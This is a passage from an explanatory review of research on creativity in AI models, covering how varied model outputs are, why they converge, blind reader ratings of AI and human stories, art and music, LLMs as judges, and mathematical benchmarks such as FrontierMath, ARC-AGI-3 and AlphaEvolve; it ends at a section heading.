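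Other evidence also suggests that the scores have different causes in people and models. Domanti and colleagues compared how closely ChatGPT-4o and 81 psychology students connected concepts in memory. People with more flexible networks of concepts tend to have more original ideas. ChatGPT-4o had a more rigid network than the less creative students, yet its AUT answers were more original than theirs. The Max Planck Society's *Creativity in Artificial Intelligence* describes another difference. When searching for ideas, some people and models keep switching between kinds of use, while others work through one kind at a time. Models were less consistent than people in their approach from one task to another, so a result on one test predicts a model's behavior on the next less reliably than it predicts a person's.

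Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that models with higher DAT scores also tended to combine more distant ideas in short pieces of writing. But they compared only three models, and both scores rely on distances between words, so some agreement was likely. People's haikus and film synopses scored higher than GPT-4's, even though GPT-4 had beaten the average person on the DAT. The researchers point out that the human writers were probably more skilled than the general public, so the study cannot show whether GPT-4's lead over the average person extends to writing.

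## Variety: whether many outputs contain many ideas

Even a model that wrote better than the average person might keep writing much the same story. Researchers call this similarity among outputs homogeneity, and a test that scores each answer separately cannot detect it. If 1,000 people each suggest a use for a brick, drawing at random on 500 equally likely ideas, together they should produce about 432 different ones. A model with only five ideas will produce just five when asked 1,000 times, even if each is more original than almost anything the people suggested.

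Wide use of a model also makes its ideas less original. If only one person in a thousand would think of a particular use for a brick, that use is unusual, but it becomes one of the most common once a chatbot has suggested it to a million people.

Variety matters most when comparing machines with humanity as a whole. In Henrich's model, crafts improve faster when learners' results vary more, and choosing the best of many attempts helps much less when the attempts are alike. A million copies of an AI model might therefore discover less than a million people of the same ability. But variety has no value in itself, and a thousand different answers to a question about the safe dose of a drug would not be useful.

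### Models compared with people

*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared seven LLMs from different companies with 102 people recruited online. Both groups took the AUT, the DAT and Forward Flow. In Forward Flow, participants start with a given word, such as "candle", and add up to 20 more, each prompted by the one before. They score well if their thoughts move far from the starting word.

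To measure variety, Wenger and Kenett combined each participant's answers to a prompt into a single text. A sentence embedding model then turned each text into a vector, much as GloVe does for single words. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, so a larger distance means more variety.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
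|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUT | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| DAT | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models were about as original as the people but much more similar to each other. On the AUT, the average distance between people's answers was 2.2 standard deviations greater than the average distance between models' answers. If the distances in both groups follow normal distributions with equal spreads, a random pair of people would differ more than a random pair of models about 94% of the time.

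Models' answers might look alike only because they are phrased the same way. Wenger and Kenett therefore reworded the AUT instructions until the models' answers were about as short as people's, then compared only one-word answers. The distances rose to 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. This halved the gap, so phrasing may explain part of it, but a substantial difference remains. Some online volunteers may also have secretly used chatbots, which would have made the human answers more alike and the measured gap smaller than the true one.

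Switching to another company's model adds little variety. In a separate AUT comparison with ten objects, five models from Meta's Llama family had an average distance of 0.441, compared with 0.445 for the seven unrelated models.

### The Artificial Hivemind

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied more realistic requests than listing unusual uses of a fork, which people rarely ask a chatbot to do. Its dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains about 26,000 open-ended requests that users had sent to GPT-4. More than half asked for creative content, and 15% asked for help with brainstorming. The researchers gave 100 of the requests to more than 70 models and reported on 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1.

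In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. When describing a range of slim iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced identical mottos for a self-help page. Most metaphors about time compared it to a river, and Jiang and colleagues identified a smaller group that compared it to a weaver.

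Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request will be fairly similar even if their ideas differ, because they share a topic and usually a length and format. A similarity of 0.8 is therefore less extreme than it seems next to the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer and colleagues had an LLM label the main idea of each answer, then compared answers with different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70, and 20% of pairs exceeded 0.8. When they grouped the answers by their embeddings instead, the median was 0.72, and 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so the models do repeat themselves, but less than the similarity scores suggest.

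Counting ideas avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and a sculptor, the next most common image, appeared in 18.4% (some answers offered several metaphors). In a set of answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

A common way to summarise such a distribution is the effective number of ideas:

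Effective number = exp(−Σ p × ln p)

Here p is the share of answers that contain a given idea, and Σ is the sum over all ideas. Four equally common ideas give an effective number of 4. If one of sixteen ideas takes 85% of the answers and the other fifteen take 1% each, the effective number is only about 2.3. Among the 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor for time, the effective number was 1.86. So Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the answers do not form two main groups, but this is because one idea dominates even more than the original description suggested. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, so it is a poor example of how models usually behave.

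Neither study compared the models with people. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test this in a small online pilot, but did not use the answers because they suspected that LLMs had written most of them. Wenger and Kenett's results are therefore better evidence that models vary less than people, although they cover only short answers to psychological tests.

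### Three years of models

Patel and colleagues tested whether models from different companies are becoming more alike. They used 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model gave one list of uses for each of ten objects in the AUT and one answer to each of the 100 Infinity-Chat requests.

The researchers divided the release dates into nine periods. Within each period, they measured the distance between answers from different providers' models, using the same embedding model as Wenger and Kenett. They fitted a straight line to the distances over time. They repeated this 1,000 times, each time choosing one model per provider in each period, so that a company with many models would not dominate the result.

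The average distance between AUT answers fell by at least 20%, from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Infinity-Chat it fell by only about 5%, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. All 1,000 lines sloped downwards for both sets of prompts, so the trend does not depend on which model represents each company.

The study collected only one answer per prompt, so it cannot show how much each model varies between attempts. It also relies on a single embedding model, which may react to changes in style as well as in ideas. Answer length could affect the results too. In Wenger and Kenett's study, instructions that led to wordier AUT answers lowered the distance between models from 0.459 to 0.427. If newer models write longer lists, they could seem to converge without sharing more ideas. Patel and colleagues recommend checking this.

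Patel and colleagues also did not measure quality, and early models may have differed partly because they made different mistakes. Their suggestion that LLMs are becoming less creative therefore goes too far. For example, one model might list dull uses for a brick in 2023 while another lists fairly original ones, and in 2026 both might list the same brilliant uses. The distance between them would have fallen to zero even though both had become more original. Zhuo and colleagues found that larger models score higher on originality, though with diminishing returns. Patel and colleagues' results support the narrower conclusion that users now gain less variety by consulting several companies' models.

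### Causes of homogeneity

Companies publish little about how they train their leading models, so most evidence on why models write alike comes from open models. One likely cause is shared data. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points out that many models learn to predict the next token on overlapping collections of web pages, then go through similar further training. If writers often compare time to a river, all these models can learn to do the same.

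In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested this with a Llama model that had learned only to predict text. They used 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five test topics, to train it to follow instructions. The model still strongly preferred one comparison for each of four test topics, so it had probably learned these preferences from its original data.

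Fortier and colleagues then tried to change the model's preferences by adding one new metaphor for each topic. When the new metaphor used the model's most common comparison, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of its answers, depending on the topic. When they added one that compared time to a sandwich, the model never used it and still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. The model learned a food comparison only after they added five to seven copies of the metaphor. They conclude that this stage of training mostly amplifies preferences the model already has.

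However, enough training examples can give a model a new habit. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) traces one open model's recurring stories about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

Human ratings are another likely cause. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favour answers that an untuned model already considers likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A little algebra shows why a mild preference can matter. Developers usually reward a model for highly rated answers but penalise it for moving far from its original probabilities. The best compromise multiplies the original probability p of each answer by exp(r/k), where r is the answer's rating and k is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that the answers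 are equally good but raters add a bonus of b × ln p for familiarity. The new probabilities are then proportional to:

p^(1 + b/k)

If b equals k, training squares the probabilities, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. If b is three times k, three answers that started at 60%, 30% and 10% end up at about 94%, 6% and less than 0.1%, even though nobody thought the rarest answer was worse.

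Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, could make models alike more directly. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much variety in meaning the small open model Olmo 3 lost at each stage of its training. One version learned to reason step by step by imitating about 2.3 million examples from two other models. Another learned to answer directly, using training data from a wider range of sources.

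| Change in variety, as a share of the original model's | Reasoning version | Direct version |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples | −62% | −38% |
| Learning from preferred and rejected answers | −4% | −23% |
| Practising tasks with checkable results | +4% | −5% |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

The reasoning version lost most of its variety while imitating its two teachers and had little left to lose afterwards. The direct version lost more when it learned from preferences. This comparison is imperfect because developers built the direct version from the reasoning version after its imitation stage, so the direct version had regained some variety rather than kept it. A third kind of model learned only through rewards and kept 93% of the original variety on average, so reward training does not have to make a model repetitive.

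Some of the lost variety was worthless because it consisted of wrong answers. On one set of programming problems, only 38% of the loss came from narrowing among correct answers, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions.

### Attempts to restore variety

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Wenger and Kenett told models to be as "novel, original, and bold as possible" and promised them $200 for the highest score. The average distance between the models' AUT answers rose from 0.459 to 0.576, which closed about 42% of the gap with people. But telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised the distance, to 0.492, so part of the gain may come from any change to the instructions.

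Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the prompt on twelve topics, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling images. With the best rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of the answers they could classify to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4, but that change could be due to chance. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that prompts could make individual ideas rarer, but the models' solutions still resembled one another and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

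Developers can also change how a program samples tokens. Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2 and used a rule called min-p to exclude any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that developers should also train models for variety. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p is a poor test of sampling methods in general, because its inventors' own data from human raters show no gain in variety.

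*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, in which a user asks a model for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This could make outputs more varied because, as *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues, a model may be able to describe how varied its answers should be without being able to vary them from one request to the next. However, the method cannot supply ideas that are not already in the model.

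Changes to training look promising, but they have to preserve quality as well as variety. Karouzos and colleagues found that the direct version's wider range of examples restored a median of 40% of the variety the reasoning version had lost. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that models can also be too varied, and that further training can move them towards a chosen level of variety from either direction.

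The difficulty is clearest in stories. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, 16 attempts at a story by the original Olmo model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories. After full training the number fell to about 2.6, yet an LLM judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. The models trained only through rewards kept their variety but won only about half their comparisons with the original model. A company that chooses between models by comparing one story at a time would therefore pick the repetitive one. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in a small Llama model and proposes combining the versions from before and after this training.

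### Effects on people's ideas

If people take ideas from similar models, their work may become more alike. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in which some writers could get story ideas from an LLM. Readers judged these writers' stories more creative and better written than those of people working alone, but the stories were more similar to one another. Each writer therefore had a good reason to use the model, even though the group's stories became less varied.

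Comparing AI help with no help doesn't show whether a human partner would have been better. Clin Lai, Roger Beaty and two colleagues tested this with 68 pairs of people and 72 people who each worked with an AI chatbot. As McAuliffe (2026) reports in *Q&A*, the partners took turns at the AUT and at writing stories. Human pairs produced about 10 uses per object, while people working with the chatbot produced about 12. The chatbot's ideas were about four times as long, at roughly 13 words each, and seemed more original until the researchers accounted for length.

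Pairs of people produced more varied ideas than people working with a chatbot, and the difference grew as they worked. A chatbot that contributes to every session will tend to repeat itself across sessions, so some of this difference is unsurprising. But when the researchers left out the partners' contributions, the ideas of people who worked with the chatbot were still less varied. Lai suggests that these participants may have been less engaged. Beaty adds that people draw on their own unusual experiences, which gives a human partner more to respond to.

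The effect probably depends on what people use AI for. A study of more than 880,000 texts, summarised in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), found that LLMs made writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. A writer who asks a chatbot to polish a finished story may therefore lose some of their voice but keep their plot. If they ask it for a plot, they may get the same one as many other people.

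## Stories, poems, images and music judged by people

Readers who see only one of a chatbot's stories cannot tell how much it resembles the others. But their ratings show whether people think a finished work is good, which tests that ask for lists of unrelated nouns cannot show. The results depend heavily on who the judges are and how developers trained the model.

### What ratings can show

In a blind test, the judges do not know who made each work. If they are ordinary readers, their ratings mainly show what people like. Being liked is one kind of value, but a high score from these readers is weak evidence of novelty, because someone who has read few poems cannot tell whether a metaphor is new or a century old.

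Experts can judge novelty better because they know more of what others have already done. Many researchers ask several experts to rate each work independently and then average their scores, a method called the consensual assessment technique. But experts can share tastes. For example, if all the judges studied creative writing in similar programmes, they may reward the prose those programmes teach.

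Labelling experiments measure how much people care about who made a work, not how creative the work is. Researchers give everyone the same work but tell some people that a person made it and others that a machine did, so any difference in the ratings must come from the label. Some studies also ask people to guess who made a work. If they cannot tell, the machine is good at imitating human work, but what it makes may still not be original.

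### Ordinary readers

In August 2026 newspapers in several countries covered *Bot or not*, a study by Deena Weisberg of Villanova University and her colleagues. According to LiFO's *Οι αναγνώστες προτίμησαν τις ιστορίες του ChatGPT από εκείνες ανθρώπων*, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told half the readers that a person had written their story and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who had actually written it.

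According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026), readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were. Believing that a person had written the story raised ratings by 3%. If these effects add up, ChatGPT's stories would still have been rated slightly higher if every story had been labeled correctly.

The study's main weakness is that it used only six stories. With so many readers, the researchers could measure the appeal of those stories precisely, but six stories cannot represent all human and machine fiction. If the quality of stories from each source has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the averages of two sets of three stories has a standard deviation of about 0.82 from the choice of stories alone, however many people read them. Three other human writers might therefore have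 won. The study doesn't support headlines as broad as TIME's *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026).

Another 905 people read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and guessed which was which. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that about 40% were right in one experiment and 52% in another. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) mentions only the lower figure. People who said they knew a lot about AI did better, but those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not.

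An informal test by the fantasy writer Mark Lawrence had a similar result. He posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog, some by AI and some by award-winning authors. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers preferred the AI stories and could not reliably identify them. The participants were self-selected, and plots are less likely to go wrong in such short stories.

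In an earlier study from 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery compared poems by ten well-known poets with poems ChatGPT had written in their styles. Their 1,634 participants identified the author correctly only 46.6% of the time, and a second group rated the AI poems higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that people without much experience of poetry prefer poems with directly stated themes and emotions and, because they expect AI poems to be bad, assume that a human wrote the ones they like. The same mistake could explain why only 40% guessed correctly in one of Weisberg's experiments.

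Models may also have become more entertaining. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reported that ChatGPT's stories were consistent and logical but less engaging than people's. In the study from two years later, ChatGPT's larger lead was in engagement, though the two studies used different stories and readers.

AI writing looks weaker when judged by sales. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, mentions a study of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which those with signs of AI writing sold fewer copies than those by people. That may be because a whole book is harder to write than a short story, but people who generate books quickly may also put less effort into editing and selling them.

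### Trained writers as judges

Experts have generally been much harsher judges. In 2024 the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues asked ten experts to judge 48 stories on fourteen yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ending felt natural. Stories from *The New Yorker* passed about 85% of these tests, while stories by three language models passed between 9% and 30%. The models are now old, and they were compared with leading writers rather than average ones, since *The New Yorker* publishes some of the best short fiction.

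In a 2025 paper, Mete Ismayilzada and colleagues used a lower human standard, average people. They had 60 people and 60 models write five-sentence stories from a few cue words. Ordinary readers rated the models' stories more creative, but experts favoured the human ones. Automatic measures were consistent with the experts' view. The models' language was complex, but their stories were less novel, surprising and varied than the human ones.

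In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared expert and ordinary readers more directly. They recruited 28 writers who had studied for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American degree in creative writing. The writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers and models received the same detailed instructions about content.

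The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) for 30 of the authors, using one author's complete works at a time. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers saw pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written passage and the one closer to the author's style, and nobody judged their own work.

The table shows how often they chose the AI passage. The figures for prompted models are approximate because they are worked out from the published odds ratios.

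| Judges | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

The odds ratios make these differences look larger. For example, the paper gives a ratio of 8.16 for the trained writers' choices on style after fine-tuning. This is the odds that the AI passage won (0.74/0.26) divided by the odds that the human passage won (0.26/0.74). The writers chose the AI passage slightly less than three times as often as the human passage (74% to 26%), not eight times as often.

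Even so, trained writers chose the fine-tuned model's prose more often than their colleagues' prose, though they chose the prompted models' prose only about a quarter of the time. When Chakrabarty and colleagues combined both groups of readers' judgments, the fine-tuned model won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors.

The MFA-trained writers, however, were imitating other authors' styles. A good novelist may be only a fair imitator of Han Kang, while the fine-tuned model had been trained on everything she had published. The experiment also didn't compare the model's writing with new work by the imitated authors. It therefore shows that a machine can beat skilled writers at short imitations, which is impressive, but it doesn't show that a machine can beat them at the writing they would choose to do.

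### Why experts and ordinary readers disagree

One reason is that experts have read more, so they recognise a formula sooner. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind studied more than 50,000 AI stories and found that they explained their themes too much and favoured tidy plots with a single thread, according to 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*. Human stories moved around more in time and made the characters' choices more morally ambiguous. A casual reader may like a clear theme and a tidy plot, but a creative writing teacher has seen both many times and may want something more difficult.

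Ordinary readers also disagree with one another. Kappa measures agreement between judges, where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means complete agreement. For the quality of prompted passages, Chakrabarty and colleagues found a kappa of 0.41 among trained writers and only 0.08 among general readers. A 57% preference for AI among general readers therefore doesn't mean that they share a taste for it. They may like different things, or some may have chosen carelessly because they were paid to complete a survey.

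The experts may also have recognised some of the AI writing, even though nobody told them who wrote each passage. Trained writers were less likely to choose a prompted passage if AI-detection software gave it a high score, whereas general readers' choices hardly varied with the score. The writers may have been responding to real faults that the software also detects, or they may have recognised ChatGPT's style and marked the passage down because they dislike AI. The data cannot fully separate these explanations.

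Experts are the better guide to whether a work is new, but ordinary readers are the better guide to whether many people will enjoy it.

### Why fine-tuning reversed the result

A chatbot asked to write like Han Kang still has its usual writing habits, including a tendency to use familiar phrases, which it learned from human ratings. The prompt changes what the model writes about and some of its vocabulary, but not its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a model trained on one novelist's books gives a higher probability to the words and rhythms she uses and a lower one to the stock phrases she avoids.

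The detection software's results support this account. It identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI writing but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested whether clichés and other measurable features of style explained why trained writers disliked passages that the software could detect. These features accounted for about 16% of the effect before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards, so most of the effect has some other cause that the researchers did not measure.

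Models fine-tuned on authors with many books did no better than models fine-tuned on authors with few, which suggests that the base model already had most of the necessary ability and that fine-tuning mainly moved it away from its usual style. The training was also cheap, at a median of $81 per author, although this excludes the human work of turning short passages into a novel. Prompted chatbots therefore did poorly in expert tests partly because of how companies train them, and their results do not set a limit on what language models can write.

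### Authorship labels

People consistently mark down work they believe a machine made. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports 16 experiments in which 27,491 people gave the same text lower ratings when they thought AI had written it. The researchers tried to remove this penalty by changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the text as a collaboration. "Nothing reliably reduced the bias", says Justin Berg, one of the researchers, in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

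People's ratings of a story may not match their behavior. Abel and Johnson had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the author Jason Brown and gave it to more than 650 people, half of whom believed Brown had written it. Those who knew it was by AI rated it lower, but they spent as much time and money on reading it as the others did. This fits badly with Kelly's claim that people cannot accept a machine's work as they accept a person's, at least if acceptance means wanting to know how the story ends.

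Labelling a story as human or AI writing also requires knowing who wrote it. According to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, readers accused three of the five winning entries in the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize of being AI writing, and a detection tool gave the same result. A separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive. If the accusations were true, the wins would be good evidence that AI stories can impress expert judges in a real competition, but detection tools make mistakes, and fine-tuned models can evade them.

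### Images and music

Pictures are a particularly clear example of the difference between how much people like a work and how creative it is. In a 2025 study, people saw pairs of artworks, one by a person and one by the image generator DALL·E 2, and tended to prefer the AI picture. A separate group identified the AI picture more often than chance, so people did not prefer it merely because they could not tell the two apart.

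Silvia Rondini and colleagues asked about creativity instead and found the opposite ranking. In their 2025 study, 255 people rated images by visual artists, people without artistic training and a Stable Diffusion model. They rated the artists' images the most creative and the untrained people's second. The model's images came third when it worked from people's ideas and last when it had little guidance. The two studies used different pictures and models, so the change of question alone may not explain the different rankings. Both models are also much less capable than the image generators of 2026.

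Selection can make a machine look better too. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander asked about 11,000 readers to sort fifty pictures into human and AI art. They were right about 60% of the time, and their two favourite pictures were both by AI. But Alexander had already left out AI pictures with obvious flaws.

Labels affect how people judge pictures, much as they do with stories. In 2023 Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-made images but labelled some of them as human art. People liked those images more and rated them higher for beauty, profundity and worth.

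Much of the evidence on music concerns whether listeners can identify AI songs. In a 2025 survey for the streaming service Deezer, 9,000 people in eight countries heard three tracks, two of them by AI, and 97% failed to sort them correctly. If passing meant getting all three right, though, seven out of eight people would fail by guessing. Another 2025 experiment, using songs from the AI service Suno, found that listeners did better when the human and AI songs in a pair resembled each other, because a difference in genre, such as folk versus techno, gives little indication of which song a machine made.

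Daniel Shank and colleagues found in 2023 that people liked classical music less if they believed AI had composed it, but believing this made no difference to how much they liked electronic music. Perhaps people already expect electronic music to sound like a machine.

### Imitating a style and founding one

Writing well in another author's style can count as exploratory creativity, because Boden's definition requires only finding something new and valuable by searching within accepted rules. A new paragraph that reads like Marilynne Robinson meets that standard if it does more than rearrange her sentences. The achievement is modest, though, because Robinson did the harder work of creating the style. In the fine-tuning experiment, people also supplied the content of each passage, so the model only had to choose the words.

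Computers could compose music that people mistook for human work long before language models. In the 1980s the composer David Cope developed a program that analysed a composer's works and produced new ones in the same style. At the University of Oregon in 1997, an audience heard a piece by Bach, one by the program and one by a music professor, all in Bach's style. The audience took the program's piece for the real Bach and the professor's for the computer's. This doesn't make the program as creative as Bach, because it learned from his works a style that he had developed himself.

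Founding a style is closer to transformational creativity. The clearest case of people adopting a machine's style is in Go. Professionals began to copy AlphaGo's habits, such as invading a corner much earlier than human teachers had advised, and they could test these moves by seeing whether they helped win games. Artists have no such test, so a new artistic style spreads only if other people come to value it.

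DeepDream, a program that Google released in 2015, may have started a new style in art. It exaggerates the patterns a neural network finds in a picture, filling clouds and buildings with eyes and dogs' faces. Some artists adopted the look and exhibited the results. But it was people who noticed that the images were worth keeping, and the program would have gone on producing them even if nobody had been interested. There seems to be no clear case of a language model starting a literary style that serious writers then adopted. When image generation in ChatGPT became very popular in 2025, the style that spread was that of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation company founded forty years earlier.

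### Language models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to rate creative work. If the ratings were reliable, they could serve as the verifier that the arts lack, and a program could write 1,000 stories and keep the best.

Early tests of language models as judges of stories gave mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), English teachers rated human stories above those of GPT-2, an early language model, as did one of OpenAI's newer models. It therefore judged better than the crowd workers in an earlier study, who could not tell the two kinds of story apart. But in Ismayilzada's study, LLM judges, like ordinary readers, rated the models' stories more creative, while experts did not.

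*Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines what LLMs look for when they judge creativity. Earlier research had found 26 standards that people use, including novelty, usefulness, enjoyment and whether a product is fashionable. Lyu and colleagues asked six models how important each standard was. On average, the models treated only 17 as important. They gave the most weight to novelty and mostly ignored brand, fashion and popularity. GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast each used 20 standards, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used only 11.

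A model's stated standards may differ from those that guide its ratings, so the researchers also had the models rate 1,103 ideas for solving workplace problems and saving water. The models' average ratings correlated at 0.50 with those of three trained people. The correlation was highest, at about 0.5, for the two models with the broadest standards and lowest, at 0.41, for the two with the narrowest.

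In a third study, 1,195 people and the same six models rated 15 products from the fundraising website Kickstarter. Some descriptions included an extra sentence about the product's reputation or market. This sentence raised people's creativity ratings but hardly changed the models'. Narrower standards are not always worse, since a famous brand does not make an invention more original. The models also gave usefulness less weight than novelty, which is a greater concern because the standard definition of creativity requires both.

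Some forms of reputation do influence LLM judges. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) compared passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident in 99 ways, with versions by GPT-4. Labelling a passage as human rather than AI writing made people about 14 percentage points more likely to prefer it, and made 13 language models acting as judges about 34 points more likely to do so.

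None of Lyu's tasks involved art, and most of the six models were small, cheap versions. But if a story judge's ratings also correlated at 0.50 with people's, choosing its favourite from 1,000 stories would bring only half the gain of using a perfect judge. The loss could be worse if developers also trained models on the judge's ratings, because the models would learn whatever the judge overvalues. Readers might not notice, because people who often consult LLM judges could gradually adopt their standards, as Lyu and colleagues suggest.

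## Reasoning and discovery in mathematics and science

Mathematics, unlike fiction, can be judged reliably, because a computer can check every step of a proof and the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste or the author's reputation. This makes mathematics a good field for testing whether a machine can produce ideas that are both new and valuable.

How creative a machine's solution is depends partly on the problem. If somebody already knows the answer, a solution is at most P-creative, because it is new only to the solver. The first solution to an open problem is H-creative. Finding it may require a long search within existing theory (exploratory creativity) or a link between distant ideas (combinational creativity). Choosing a new problem or inventing a new concept, such as the square root of minus one, comes closest to transformational creativity.

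### Problems with known answers

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. When Epoch released the hardest group, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43 problems. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models. The corrections dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so even an answer key can be an imperfect check on a model's answers.

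ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to discovery. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The best model scored 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation gives Astra two scores from the same day in September, 62.7% and 99.9%.

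The gap comes from the harness, the program that connects a model to the game. A harness sends the model each new screen, returns its moves and controls how much of the earlier game the model can still see. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's model. The higher score came from a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the record of earlier play. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long game it may lose track of a rule it found fifty moves earlier. OpenAI's features probably help it keep track of such discoveries.

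The lower score is better for comparing models, but the higher one is more relevant to what a machine can achieve, since people usually use a model with software around it. Both scores are far higher than the 2023 experiments by Yiu and colleagues would suggest. In those experiments, language models often failed to work out which objects made a machine light up. But a person designed each of the games behind the two scores and already knew how to win it.

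A full argument is harder to grade than a numerical answer. In February 2026 a group of experts set ten research-level problems, called First Proof, which they had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple had been open for years before the experts solved them. OpenAI ran a model on all ten, but experts had to review its proofs to establish whether they were correct. Much of the later progress came from having computers check proofs instead.

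### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, looks for better programs rather than proofs. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a scoring function that automatically rates the program's performance as a number. AlphaEvolve then shows a language model some earlier programs with good scores, and the model proposes changes. AlphaEvolve runs and scores the new versions and stores the promising ones in a database, so that later rounds can build on them. The database also keeps some programs that differ from the top-scoring ones, because the best approach may not score highest at first.

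AlphaEvolve is best known for finding a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, with 48 multiplications. The method taught in school takes 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice handles the 4 by 4 case with 7 × 7, or 49. DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%.

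This is variation and selection, with a language model supplying the variations. It is exploratory creativity, because people fixed the goal and the rules in advance. They also chose problems in which a better answer gets a higher score, which is not true of most mathematical questions.

### What Lean checks

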